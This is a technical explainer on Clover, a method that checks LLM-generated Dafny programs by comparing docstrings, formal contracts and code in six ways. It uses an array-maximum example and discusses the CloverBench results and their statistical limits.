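# Cross-checking docstrings, formal contracts and code for mutual consistency

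## Three descriptions of one function

Cross-checking docstrings, contracts and code screens programs for mistakes. Researchers developed it mainly for programs that come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A programmer can describe one function in three ways. The docstring describes in plain language what the function should do. The contract states the same requirement in logic, specifying which inputs the function may receive and what must be true of the result. The code is the version a computer can run. If two of these conflict, at least one is wrong, and a tool that detects the conflict can reject the program before anyone relies on it.

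*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known tool of this kind, also called Clover. It works on programs in Dafny, a programming language whose programs include their contracts. Dafny comes with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its contract on every permitted input. Dafny is also used in industry. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services spent four years building an authorization engine in Dafny to replace one that ran a billion times per second.

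### The largest element of an array

Sun and colleagues explain their method using a function that finds the largest number in an array (a numbered row of integers). The version below differs from theirs only in small details.

```
// Returns the largest value in the array a.
method MaxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]
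  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j]
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> m >= a[j]
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < n && m == a[j]
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The text after the two slashes is the docstring. The three lines below the method's name, which start with `requires` or `ensures`, are the contract.

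A precondition, which Dafny marks with `requires`, is a condition that the caller must guarantee before calling the function and that the function's author may assume. Here the array must have at least one element, because an empty array has no largest element. Without this precondition, Dafny would reject the program, since `a[0]` might not exist.

A postcondition, marked with `ensures`, must hold when the function returns. This contract has two. The bound postcondition requires the result `m` to be at least as large as every element. The membership postcondition requires `m` to equal some element. For the array [3, 9, 4], the bound postcondition excludes 3 and 4, the membership postcondition excludes 10 and 1000, and only 9 satisfies both.

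The two postconditions leave exactly one possible answer for every array. The example file *maximum.dfy* in Debian Linux's Dafny package contains a proof of this for a nearly identical function, and Dafny finds the proof without help. If two numbers both meet the postconditions, each is an element and is at least as large as every element, so neither can exceed the other and they are equal.

The code is between the outer braces. It stores the element at position 0 in `m` as the largest so far (Dafny counts positions from zero), then goes through the rest of the array and updates `m` whenever it finds a larger element. The variable `n` counts the elements it has already checked.

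The three lines that start with `invariant` do nothing when the program runs. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when execution reaches the loop and after every pass through it. Together, the invariants here mean that `m` is the largest of the first `n` elements. Sun and colleagues count invariants as part of the code, because an invariant has no meaning apart from its loop, and include only preconditions and postconditions in the contract.

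### What the verifier proves

Dafny uses deductive verification, which turns the question of whether code meets its contract into logical formulas and tries to prove them. Leino (2016) describes the steps in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*. The verifier first translates the code and contract into Boogie, a simpler intermediate language. It then derives formulas called verification conditions from the translation and passes them to an automatic theorem prover.

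The verifier works backwards through the code, computing each statement's weakest precondition, which is the least that must hold before the statement for some desired condition to hold after it. For example, the last statement of the loop is `n := n + 1`, and the desired condition after it is `n <= a.Length`, so the weakest precondition is `n + 1 <= a.Length`. The loop body runs only while `n < a.Length`, which is equivalent for whole numbers, so this part of the proof succeeds.

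A loop needs special treatment because the verifier cannot know in advance how many passes it will make. The invariants solve this by turning the proof into an induction on the number of passes. If `Inv(n, m)` stands for the three invariants together, the main verification conditions for the example are these:

```
on entry:      a.Length > 0                ==>  Inv(1, a[0])
on each pass:  Inv(n, m) && n < a.Length   ==>  Inv(n + 1, max(m, a[n]))
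on exit:       Inv(n, m) && n >= a.Length  ==>  both postconditions
```

When the loop stops, `n` is at least the length of the array, and by the range invariant it is also at most the length, so the two are equal. The invariant about the largest of the first `n` elements therefore applies to the whole array. Dafny also proves that the code never reads outside the array. It proves that the loop ends by showing that `a.Length - n` shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

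An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the proving. It searches for values that make a logical formula about integers, arrays and similar objects true. To prove a verification condition, the verifier gives the solver the condition's negation. For the exit condition, the solver looks for an array and values of `n` and `m` where the invariants hold and the loop has finished but a postcondition fails. If it shows that no such values exist, the condition holds for arrays of every length and content, which no finite set of tests could establish. If it finds candidate values, they may point to a real bug.

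Sometimes the solver stops without an answer, because no procedure can settle every formula of this kind. A failed verification can therefore mean either that the code and the contract conflict or that Dafny could not find a proof, as the official guide *Getting Started with Dafny* explains. If the membership invariant were deleted from the example, the code would still return the right number every time, but Dafny could no longer prove the membership postcondition. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives this ambiguity and contracts that are too weak as the two reasons why a verifier's verdict is not enough by itself.

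A verifier can need a hint to prove even a simple, true fact. A course file from the University of Utah builds an array of the numbers from −n to n − 1, finds its maximum, and asserts that the maximum is at least n − 1. According to a comment in the file, verification succeeds only because the programmer added a line that mentions the last element of the array. That line gives the solver the one instance of the "for every element" statement that the proof requires.

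### What the proof leaves open

If we delete only the membership postcondition, the code still verifies, since there is less to prove. But the contract now also permits any number larger than every element. For [3, 9, 4], it allows 9, 10 and 1000. If someone added the line `m := m + 1` after the loop, the function would return 10 for this input. Dafny would still accept the program, and the proof would be sound, even though the function would be wrong on every input.

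Deleting the bound postcondition instead has a similar effect. The function may then return any element, so one that always returns `a[0]` passes. The Dafny guide gives an even shorter example, in which the contract for an absolute-value function requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that always returns 0 meets it. According to the guide, contracts shift the programmer's burden from writing code without bugs to writing contracts without bugs.

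The Utah course file contains a real example of the weakened contract for the maximum. Its `Max` function has only the bound postcondition. The omission does no harm there, because the claim about n − 1 needs only the bound, but the message "verified" would be the same if the omission mattered.

The docstring offers no protection because Dafny treats it as a comment and ignores it. In the Debian file, for example, the opening comment describes the function as fully specified by two *preconditions*, but the code has one precondition and two postconditions. No verifier would have caught this error, though it is harmless.

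Larger systems have the same problem, with more at stake. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a study of three formally verified distributed systems in which researchers found faults in the contracts. They exploited one with a small patch that disabled the removal of duplicate requests, and the faulty code still verified. The paper also cites IronSpec, a project that found ten faults in the contracts of six verified Dafny systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

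Careful reading does not reliably catch such gaps either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays. The contract required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it for any two arrays, including identical ones.

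This matters more now that language models write contracts as well as code. In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a model turns the user's requirement into a contract, code is written to satisfy the contract, and a proof then connects the two. Some projects still supply the contract themselves. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) provide 250 programming problems with contracts and have the model write the code and proof. But *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) has models write the contracts too, and uses test cases to check them. If one model writes both contract and code, a successful proof shows that the two are consistent, but not that they describe the function someone wanted. Lahiri adds that many developers now accept such code with little or no review, so there is often no one to notice if the function is the wrong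 one.

### Agreement in place of correctness

No tool can make the ideal check, which would compare the program with what the user meant. The intention is in the user's head, and the written request often fits more than one intention, so only the user can say which is right. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single 2 kept, and another expects [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number removed altogether.

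A tool can only compare one artifact with another, so the three-way check by Sun and colleagues tests for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency, which is easier to check, means that the artifacts describe the same behaviour. Correctness also requires that behaviour to be what the person wanted.

Sun and colleagues call a docstring and a contract consistent when each implies the other. They also require every artifact to determine a single result for every permitted input. This excludes a function that may return the position of any largest element, because [9, 3, 9] has two acceptable answers.

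The weakened contract shows what the extra comparisons add. Suppose someone sees only the docstring, "Returns the largest value in the array a", and writes a new contract from it. A competent attempt will contain both postconditions, since the largest value *in* the array has to be one of its elements. For [3, 9, 4], a result of 10 satisfies the weakened contract but violates the new one, so the check rejects the program even though the verifier passed it. Clover automates this kind of comparison by having a language model rebuild one artifact from another.

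A docstring, contract and code can agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants the strongest vibration in a series of sensor readings, where −12 is stronger than 9. If the request to the model is "find the largest value", all three artifacts may give 9 for the readings [−12, 5, 9], so every comparison between them succeeds even though the engineer needed 12. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that their check cannot detect an edge case missing from all three. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that a mistake in one artifact is unlikely to recur in the others. The artifacts can also disagree when the code is correct, as in Debian's file, where the comment misdescribes the contract.

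Any check of this sort can make a wrong acceptance, passing artifacts that are mistaken, or a wrong rejection, failing artifacts that are correct and consistent. Many papers, including *Clover*, call these false positives and false negatives, where "positive" means that the program passed. The verifier can make both errors when it is used alone to test what the person wanted. It wrongly accepts the function that returns 10 under the weakened contract, and it wrongly rejects the original function if the membership invariant is missing.

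A wrong rejection wastes effort, because somebody has to generate the program again or inspect it by hand, but it puts no faulty code into use. A wrong acceptance releases a faulty program with a certificate attached, and people may then examine it less closely than they would unverified code. Both kinds of error matter when judging a checker, because one that rejected every program would have no wrong acceptances.

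## How Clover's six checks work

Clover works in two phases. The generation phase produces a docstring, a contract and code for one function. The verification phase compares the three and accepts or rejects the program. Sun and colleagues at Stanford University and VMware Research released the method as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2024 at SAIV, a symposium on AI verification.

The generation phase may use any method. A language model can write all three artifacts, or a programmer can supply some and the model the rest. Someone verifying an old program already has the code and may need only a contract and a docstring. The checks are the same in every case because they use only the artifacts, not information about their source. A user can therefore have a model write many versions of a program and keep one that passes. Sun and colleagues tried this with 20 versions of each function,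 all generated from its docstring.

Most code generators produce only code and a docstring. Comparing those two would reveal some inconsistencies, but a docstring is too imprecise to establish that the code is correct. Clover therefore also requires a formal contract, so that a verifier can try to prove that the code satisfies it.

Clover checks each pair among the docstring, formal contract and code in both directions, which makes six checks, and a program must pass all of them. Five use reconstruction, in which a language model writes a new version of one artifact from another and Clover compares it with the original. The sixth is ordinary verification with Dafny.

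| Check | Starting point | What the model writes | How Clover decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | code and contract | nothing | Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the contract |
| anno-complete | contract | code | Clover runs the new and original code on five inputs |
| doc2anno | docstring | contract | Dafny tries to prove that the two contracts are equivalent |
| anno2doc | contract | docstring | a language model compares the two docstrings |
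| doc2code | docstring | code | Clover runs the new and original code on five inputs |
| code2doc | code | docstring | a language model compares the two docstrings |

In these names, "anno" is short for "annotations", the paper's word for the contract. Sun and colleagues use GPT-4 to write the new artifacts and to compare docstrings. They hypothesize that if a program passes, its code meets the contract, its contract captures everything the code does, and its docstring matches both.

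### The array maximum in each check

The first check, anno-sound, uses Dafny to verify the complete function, including its loop invariants, without a language model. The array maximum function passes. If Dafny finds no proof, Clover rejects the program, even if the only fault is a missing invariant.

Anno-complete tests for contracts that are too weak. GPT-4 receives the contract without the code, in this form:

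```
method foo(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j]
{
  //TOFILL
}
```

GPT-4 has to replace the `//TOFILL` marker with working code. In Sun and colleagues' example, GPT-4's loop starts at position 0, while the original starts at position 1. The new code compares the first element with itself, which doesn't change the result. Clover runs both versions on five arrays, finds the same output each time, and passes the contract. Dafny could not prove the new code correct because it has no loop invariants, but this check only requires code that runs.

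A weak contract gives the model less information about what the code should do. For example, the contract for the absolute-value function in the Dafny guide requires only that the result not be negative. Code that always returns 0 meets this contract, and so does code that squares its input. If GPT-4 wrote either one, its output for −5 would differ from the original's 5, and Clover would reject the program.

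For doc2anno, GPT-4 receives the docstring and the function's first line, which gives the input and output types. From the docstring "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a", it wrote a contract with the same precondition and two postconditions as the original. The contracts differ only in notation. For example, the new one requires each element to be at most `m`, while the original requires `m` to be at least as large as each element. Dafny proves that the two contracts are equivalent. If the original lacked the postcondition that `m` is in the array, Dafny could not prove this and Clover would reject the program.

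Many contracts can be true of one function, so the prompt specifies the weakest preconditions (the fewest demands on the caller) and the strongest postconditions (the most information about the result). It also includes an instruction not to assume that an array contains any elements. Without these instructions, a model might write a contract that requires at least two elements, or one that guarantees only that the result is one of the elements. Both would be true of a function that returns an array's maximum, but neither would be equivalent to the original contract.

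Anno2doc uses the same two artifacts in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote a description from the contract, stating that the method returns the maximum value in the array, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. In a separate call, GPT-4 compared this description with the original docstring and judged the two equivalent.

In doc2code, a language model writes new code from the docstring, and Clover runs the new code and the original on the same five arrays. Suppose the docstring asks for the largest element, but the contract specifies the smallest and the code returns it. Dafny would verify this program because the code meets its contract. But doc2code would reject it, because for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] the new code would return 5 and the original would return 1.

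In code2doc, GPT-4 reads the code and describes what it does, and a separate call compares the description with the docstring. Clover prompts the model to leave out implementation details, since most docstrings describe what a function returns rather than how its loop works. Because the code alone may not show which inputs the function permits, Clover inserts the preconditions into it as `assert` statements, which give conditions that must hold at that point. For the array maximum, the inserted line requires the array to have at least one element.

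### The procedure step by step

The published algorithm performs the checks in the order below. If any step fails, Clover stops and rejects the program.

1. Ask Dafny to prove that the code meets the contract (anno-sound).
2. Have the model write code from the contract. If the code does not compile, send back the error messages and let the model try again, up to three tries in total. Run the new and original code on the test inputs and compare the outputs (anno-complete).
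3. Have the model write code from the docstring, again with up to three tries, and compare the outputs in the same way (doc2code).
4. Have the model write three docstrings from the code. At least one must be equivalent to the original (code2doc).
5. Have the model write a contract from the docstring, with up to three tries to produce one that compiles. Ask Dafny to prove that it is equivalent to the original (doc2anno).
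6. Have the model write three docstrings from the contract. At least one must be equivalent to the original (anno2doc).
7. Accept the program.

Clover uses its three attempts differently for docstrings than for code and contracts. When GPT-4 writes code or a contract, it tries again only if the text does not compile. Clover compares the first version that compiles with the original, and a mismatch ends the run. Docstrings do not have to compile, so GPT-4 writes three of them, any of which can match. This makes the two docstring checks more lenient, even before we consider how Clover compares the texts.

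GPT-4 often wrote invalid Dafny, probably because its training data contained little of the language, so the error messages help. In one example from the generation phase, it left out the `modifies` clause, which Dafny requires in the contract of a method that changes an array. It added the clause on its next try, after receiving the error message. GPT-4 also tended to use outdated notation. For example, it ended every line of its contract for the array maximum with a semicolon, which only older versions of Dafny required.

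Clover can also run each check several times. Sun and colleagues call the number of runs k and report results for k = 1 and k = 10. A check passes if any of its k runs succeeds, so a program can pass even if doc2anno succeeds only on its fourth run and doc2code only on its ninth. Repetition helps a correct program pass despite an occasional GPT-4 error, but it also gives a faulty program more chances to pass.

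Running all the checks once takes at most 21 calls to the model: nine to write code and contracts, six to write docstrings, and six to compare docstrings. With k = 10, the maximum is 210.

### How reliable each comparison is

A better test can replace any of Clover's equivalence tests without changes to the rest of the method. The three tests that Sun and colleagues use differ greatly in strictness.

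To compare two contracts, Clover writes their equivalence as a lemma, which in Dafny is a statement for the verifier to prove. A script prepares a template for each function, and Clover inserts the new contract into it. In simplified form, the lemma about the postconditions of the array maximum looks like this:

```
lemma SamePostconditions(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures OriginalPost(a, m) <==> NewPost(a, m)
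{
}
```

Here `OriginalPost` stands for the two postconditions of the original contract, and `NewPost` for those that the model wrote. The symbol `<==>` means that each side is true exactly when the other is. Dafny must prove both this lemma and a similar one for the preconditions. The `requires` line limits the comparison of postconditions to inputs that both contracts permit. The postconditions may differ on other inputs, because neither contract guarantees anything there.

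This test is sound, meaning it succeeds only if the contracts are equivalent. A proof covers every array and every possible result, so a contract that is even slightly too weak or too strong cannot pass as equivalent to a correct one.

But Dafny can fail to prove a true lemma. The empty braces at the end of the lemma give Dafny no hints, and some equivalences need one. Sun and colleagues encountered this with a function that reports whether a given value appears exactly once in an array. The original and new postconditions described the same property, but Dafny could not prove them equivalent, and the function failed doc2anno even with ten repetitions. A contract can express this property by requiring that the value's count be one, or by requiring that some position hold the value and no other position do so. Proving that these two forms are equivalent takes a proof about counting, which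 Dafny may not find without help.

The test for code is simpler. Clover runs the original and the new version on five inputs and treats them as equivalent if all five outputs match. For the array maximum, the inputs are:

- [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
- [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5]
- [0, 0, 0]
- [5, 10]
- [99]

These inputs expose some obvious mistakes. Code that always returns the first element gives 1 instead of 5 for the ascending array, and code that always returns the last element gives −5 instead of −1 for the negative numbers. However, each of these arrays has its largest value at one end, so code that returns the larger of the first and last elements would pass all five tests, even though it returns 4 instead of 9 for [3, 9, 4].

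If the outputs differ, the two versions behave differently, but the mistake may be in the code that GPT-4 has just written, so a rejection does not prove that the original program is wrong. The check also needs inputs. Each program in Sun and colleagues' experiments comes with five, but anyone who wants to check a new function must supply some. Sun and colleagues considered five inputs sufficient for their short textbook programs. They mention stricter alternatives, including a formal proof that two programs are equivalent and concolic testing, which runs a program on actual values and uses the branches it takes to find further inputs.

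Clover compares two docstrings by asking GPT-4 to answer yes or no to whether they describe exactly the same functional behaviour. The instructions require all details to match, but Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to answer yes. It was good at detecting contradictions but often missed information that appeared in only one docstring.

For example, the weakened contract for the array maximum has only the bound postcondition. From this, GPT-4 might write that the function returns a number at least as large as every element. This description omits the requirement that the number be in the array, but it does not contradict the docstring, "Returns the largest value in the array a", so anno2doc could easily pass the weak contract.

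The strictness of a reconstruction check therefore depends mainly on which artifact the model writes. Doc2anno and anno2doc both compare the contract with the docstring, but doc2anno requires a proof of equivalence, while anno2doc requires only GPT-4's judgment. If reconstructions and equivalence tests were perfect, one of the two checks would be enough. Because they aren't, running both gives Clover another chance to find a conflict. Sun and colleagues found that Clover made no wrong acceptances in their experiments, which they attribute largely to Dafny's proofs and the comparison of outputs. Doc2anno rejected more of their deliberately faulty programs than any other check.

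### Keeping each reconstruction independent

A reconstruction provides evidence only if the model works from the starting artifact alone. If GPT-4 could see the original code while rewriting it, it could copy the code, mistakes included, and the outputs would always match. Clover therefore replaces the function's body with the `//TOFILL` marker before anno-complete.

Error messages can also give the model information it isn't supposed to have. In doc2anno, Clover compiles the new contract with an empty function body, so the messages cannot reveal anything about the original code. In doc2code, it sends back only the compiler's messages. The verifier's messages would identify postconditions that the new code fails to meet, so the model would be working partly from the contract. Anno-complete does not have this problem, because the model already has the contract. The paper describes the feedback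 in anno-complete as coming from the compiler in one passage and from the verifier in another.

Function names can also give GPT-4 hints. Sun and colleagues noticed that it sometimes wrote the correct code from an incomplete docstring or contract, and that a descriptive first line often revealed the function's purpose. Suppose a contract contains only the bound postcondition and the function is called `maxArray`. GPT-4 would probably write code that finds the maximum, the code's outputs would match the original's, and the gap in the contract would go unnoticed. To make this less likely, the researchers replaced descriptive names with neutral ones such as `foo`. Their published doc2anno example keeps the name `maxArray`, but the name reveals little there because the docstring already asks for the maximum.

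Even with a neutral name, the bound postcondition alone still resembles part of a contract for the maximum. GPT-4's training data probably included many such functions in other languages, so the model may supply the missing requirement itself. Anno-complete would then pass a weak contract because of GPT-4's training rather than the contract's content.

Clover also uses separate GPT-4 calls to write a docstring and to compare it with the original. The comparison call has no record of the earlier one, so GPT-4 cannot simply repeat a conclusion it has already reached. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the model itself remains. If GPT-4 misunderstands a phrase when it writes a docstring, it may misunderstand the phrase in the same way when it compares the two texts.

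The artifacts overlap somewhat in code2doc. The inserted `assert` statements come from the contract, and the code keeps its loop invariants, which for the array maximum are almost the same as the postconditions. GPT-4 can therefore base its description partly on these formulas instead of working out what the loop does. If the program has passed anno-sound, the invariants are correct, because Dafny has proved that they hold for the code. But they still make the task easier than describing the executable statements alone.

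### Which programs Clover can check

Clover handles one method at a time, without helper functions. A helper is a function or logical definition that another function refers to by name. For example, the contract of a sorting method might contain the condition `Sorted(a)`, with `Sorted` defined elsewhere in the program. A model that writes a new contract from the docstring would have to invent its own definition, and Dafny would then have to prove that the two definitions agree. The prompts avoid this by telling the model not to define its own functions.

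This restriction excludes many ordinary programs. Sun and colleagues also applied Clover to 50 short Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python, and 15 were out of scope because they needed helper functions or definitions. They rewrote another program, which moves all the zeros in an array to the end, to remove its helper for swapping two elements.

Each artifact must determine a single output for every permitted input. This requirement excluded two more of the 50 programs because their docstrings were not precise enough. Clover's comparison of code depends on it. If a function may return the position of any largest element, the original code might return 0 for [9, 3, 9] and the new code might return 2. Clover would then reject the program even though both answers are correct. Dafny could still compare two contracts for such a function, because equivalent contracts can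 permit the same set of answers.

Clover checks only what a function does, not how it does it or how long it takes. A contract can require an array to be sorted at the end, but it cannot easily require a particular sorting algorithm. A very slow sorting method can therefore pass all six checks.

The method can work with languages other than Dafny, but it needs a verifier for the language and a language model that can read and write it. Sun and colleagues also tried it with Verus, a verifier for part of Rust. The notation for Verus contracts was so new that they began each prompt with a few examples of it.

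## What Clover's experiments measured

To measure how often Clover is right, Sun and colleagues needed programs they already knew to be correct or faulty. The popular collections of programming problems had no contracts, so the team wrote its own, CloverBench. It has 60 short Dafny programs like those in introductory textbooks, including binary search, bubble sort and a palindrome test. Some are even shorter, such as one that returns the number seven.

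Each program comes in five versions. One is correct, with a docstring, contract and code that the researchers checked by hand. The other four each contain a deliberate mistake, but their code still meets their contract, so Dafny verifies all 240 incorrect versions.

### The altered programs

A mistake can be in the docstring, the contract, the code or any combination of these, which gives seven classes, C1 to C7. CloverBench includes four of them. The paper describes the classes without printing the altered programs, but for the array maximum they could look like this:

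| Class | What changes | Possible version of the array maximum |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | docstring | The docstring says "Returns an element of the array a" |
| C2 | contract | The contract lacks the membership postcondition |
| C3 | docstring and contract | The contract lacks the membership postcondition, and the docstring says "Returns a number at least as large as every element of a" |
| C6 | contract and code | The contract and code are for the smallest element, but the docstring still asks for the largest |

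In C1, the docstring is too weak or too strong, as an outdated comment might be. In C2, the contract is too weak, as in the earlier examples. In C3, the docstring and contract are too weak in the same way, so they agree, but the code does more than either requires. We would expect C6 if a model misinterpreted the request and then wrote a contract and code for the same wrong function.

Sun and colleagues left out C4, which changes only the code, and C5, which changes the code and the docstring. In both classes the contract is still correct and permits only one result for each input. Dafny rejects code that returns anything else, so the other five checks are not needed to catch the error.

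C7 changes all three artifacts. Sun and colleagues argue that if the changes conflict, the mistake should be easier to detect than in the other classes. If the changes agree, the result is a correct program for a different function, which may not be the one the user wanted, as with the engineer who needed the strongest vibration. Sun and colleagues write that they have never seen all three artifacts share a mistake in their experiments, but CloverBench contains no such program, so the experiments don't show how Clover handles one.

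### Results for the correct programs

With GPT-4, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when it ran each check once. With ten repetitions (k = 10), it accepted 52 (87%). Sun and colleagues also report how many programs passed each check:

| Check | Passed at k = 1 | Passed at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | 60 | 60 |
| anno-complete | 53 | 57 |
| doc2anno | 51 | 53 |
| anno2doc | 60 | 60 |
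| code2doc | 58 | 60 |
| doc2code | 49 | 56 |
| all six | 45 | 52 |

Most of the wrong rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, which is why repetition helped doc2code so much, though it helped doc2anno less. Of the eight correct programs that Clover still rejected at k = 10, seven failed doc2anno, and four of those failed no other check. One of the four tests whether a value appears exactly once, and Dafny could not prove that two equivalent contracts for it were equivalent.

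The perfect scores for anno2doc and code2doc at k = 10 are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because GPT-4 compares docstrings leniently. A check that always answered yes would also have scored 60. Results on the altered programs show how much each check can detect.

### Which checks caught the mistakes

Clover accepted none of the 240 altered programs at either k = 1 or k = 10. For this experiment, Sun and colleagues ran all six checks on every program instead of stopping at the first failure, so their results show which checks found each mistake. The table gives the number of programs that each check rejected, out of 60 in each class. The first number is for k = 1 and the second for k = 10.

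| Check | C1 | C2 | C3 | C6 | All 240 at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anno-sound | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| anno-complete | 7 → 3 | 26 → 16 | 26 → 21 | 33 → 27 | 67 |
| doc2anno | 57 → 54 | 60 → 60 | 44 → 30 | 60 → 60 | 204 |
| anno2doc | 42 → 34 | – → 13 | – → 4 | 42 → 27 | 78 |
| code2doc | 57 → 54 | 0 → 0 | 51 → 43 | 43 → 40 | 137 |
| doc2code | 39 → 37 | 11 → 4 | 31 → 18 | 58 → 55 | 114 |

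The dashes replace two values that the paper gives as both "24/60" and "60%", which cannot both be right.

Doc2anno rejected every program in C2 and C6, because a contract written from the correct docstring was never provably equivalent to the altered one. At k = 10, 51 of the 240 altered programs (about a fifth) failed only doc2anno, so Clover would have accepted them without that check. Another 19 failed only code2doc, and two failed only anno-complete.

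By contrast, removing both doc2code and anno2doc at k = 10 would not have changed Clover's decision on any of the 300 programs, because every program that failed either of them, correct or altered, also failed at least one of the other checks. The two checks might still matter for other programs or with another model.

Anno-complete is meant to detect weak contracts, but it rejected only 16 of the 60 in C2 at k = 10. For the other 44, GPT-4 still wrote code from the weak contract whose outputs matched the original's. Results differed even between two almost identical functions. The weakened contract for the array maximum failed anno-complete even after ten attempts, while the one for the array minimum passed every check except doc2anno.

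The docstring comparison was also poor at finding weak contracts. In C2, where the new description is likely to omit a requirement, anno2doc rejected only 13 programs at k = 10. But in C3, where the original docstring omits it, code2doc rejected 43 of the 60. So GPT-4 sometimes noticed an omission, but not reliably enough for a user to depend on it.

### Rejections for the wrong reason

Some of the rejections were unrelated to the deliberate mistake. In C2 the docstring and code are both intact, so doc2code has no conflict to find, but it still rejected 11 programs at k = 1 and four at k = 10, the same numbers as among the correct programs. Anno-complete shows the same pattern in C1, where the contract and code are intact. These numbers measure how often GPT-4 failed to write a working version of the function, and they would be lower with a model that was better at writing Dafny.

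Clover rejected eight correct programs at k = 10, so the 32 altered versions of those programs are weak evidence that it can detect mistakes. The other 208 altered versions are a fairer test. One of the eight programs converts the keys of a map, a table that links keys to values. GPT-4 could not reconstruct its code or its contract, so the correct version and all four altered versions failed the same three checks: anno-complete, doc2anno and doc2code.

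Accidental rejections matter most in C3. Its docstrings and contracts agree, so a perfect doc2anno check would pass all 60 programs. The actual check rejected 30 of them at k = 10, perhaps because the prompt asks for the strongest postconditions and GPT-4 restored a requirement missing from the weakened docstring. Ten of the 30 passed every other check. A model that followed the weakened docstrings exactly would write the weakened contracts, so those ten would pass doc2anno and Clover would accept them, unless the model also did better on another check, such as code2doc.

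In C6, the contract and the code agree, but anno-complete rejected 27 programs at k = 10, compared with three of the correct ones. The altered contracts may have been too vague to determine a single result. Or GPT-4 may have been good at rebuilding familiar textbook functions and much worse at rebuilding the unusual ones that the alterations produced. Sun and colleagues wrote CloverBench themselves, but they warn that GPT-4 had probably seen similar programs during training. If familiarity explains the difference, Clover would accept fewer than 87% of correct programs for lesser-known functions.

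### What zero out of 240 supports

A rate of zero in an experiment does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose Clover accepts each faulty program with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts none of 240 is then (1 − p)^240. A 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

```
(1 - p)^240 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/240) = 0.0124 (approximately)
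```

A result of zero would be unlikely if the true rate were higher than about 1.24%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases gives 1.25%.

However, the 240 cases are not independent. They are four versions of each of 60 programs, and a function that is hard for GPT-4 in one version is likely to be hard in the others. If all four versions of a program always had the same outcome, there would be only 60 independent cases and the upper bound would be close to 5%. Also leaving out the eight programs whose correct versions failed would reduce the number to 52 and raise the bound to about 5.6%. Even the 60 programs are not entirely separate, since five swap two values, four triple a number and three are linear searches.

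The true bound for programs like these is probably between 1% and 6%. It does not apply to longer programs, or to mistakes that people and models make in practice, which may differ from the ones the researchers planted. Sun and colleagues argue that their altered programs should be harder to reject than typical faulty ones, because they chose only mistakes that pass Dafny. The argument is fair for C1 to C6, but it does not cover mistakes shared by all three artifacts.

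A user also needs to know what share of the accepted programs are faulty, which depends on the share of faulty programs among those checked. Suppose Clover accepted 5% of faulty programs and 87% of correct ones. If a model wrote 1,000 programs and 900 were faulty, Clover would accept 45 faulty programs and 87 correct ones, so about a third of the accepted programs would be faulty. If only 100 of the 1,000 were faulty, it would accept 5 faulty programs and 783 correct ones, and fewer than 1% of the accepted programs would be faulty.

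### Programs that GPT-4 wrote itself

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used Clover to choose among programs from GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 each of the 60 docstrings and asked for both a contract and code. GPT-4 got 24 of the 60 right on the first try. With 20 independent tries, it produced at least one correct answer for 41. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one.

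Used this way, Clover would have returned a correct program for 39 functions and nothing for the other 21. GPT-4 never wrote a correct bubble sort or selection sort in 20 tries, for example, so Clover had no correct program to accept.

Of the 1,200 candidates, 652 were wrong, and Clover rejected them all. This looks like much stronger evidence than the 240 altered programs, but the paper does not report how many Dafny alone would have rejected. That number could be large, since GPT-4 often wrote invalid Dafny. Clover also accepted 490 of the 548 correct candidates (89%), although easy functions dominate this figure. GPT-4 got all 20 tries right for several of them, including the one that returns seven.

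When given the contract, GPT-4 wrote correct code for up to 53 of the 60 programs. When given the code and asked for the contract and loop invariants, it succeeded on 28 in one try and on 41 with three tries and Dafny's error messages.

### Mistakes in existing programs

MBPP-DFY-50 is a collection of 50 programs that other researchers had translated from Python. Seventeen were out of scope. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected nine.

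Sun and colleagues then examined all 33 programs. They judged the 24 accepted programs to be correct. Of the nine rejected programs, six were incorrect and three were correct. Clover therefore accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs (89%) and 24 of the full set of 50 (48%).

These six mistakes are especially informative because nobody planted them. In four of the programs, the docstring and the contract disagree about which inputs the function permits. One docstring says that a function for checking whether an array is sorted accepts empty arrays, for example, while the contract requires at least one element. The other two programs have postconditions that are too weak. (The text of the paper counts five programs of the first kind and one of the second, but the programs in its appendix show four and two.)

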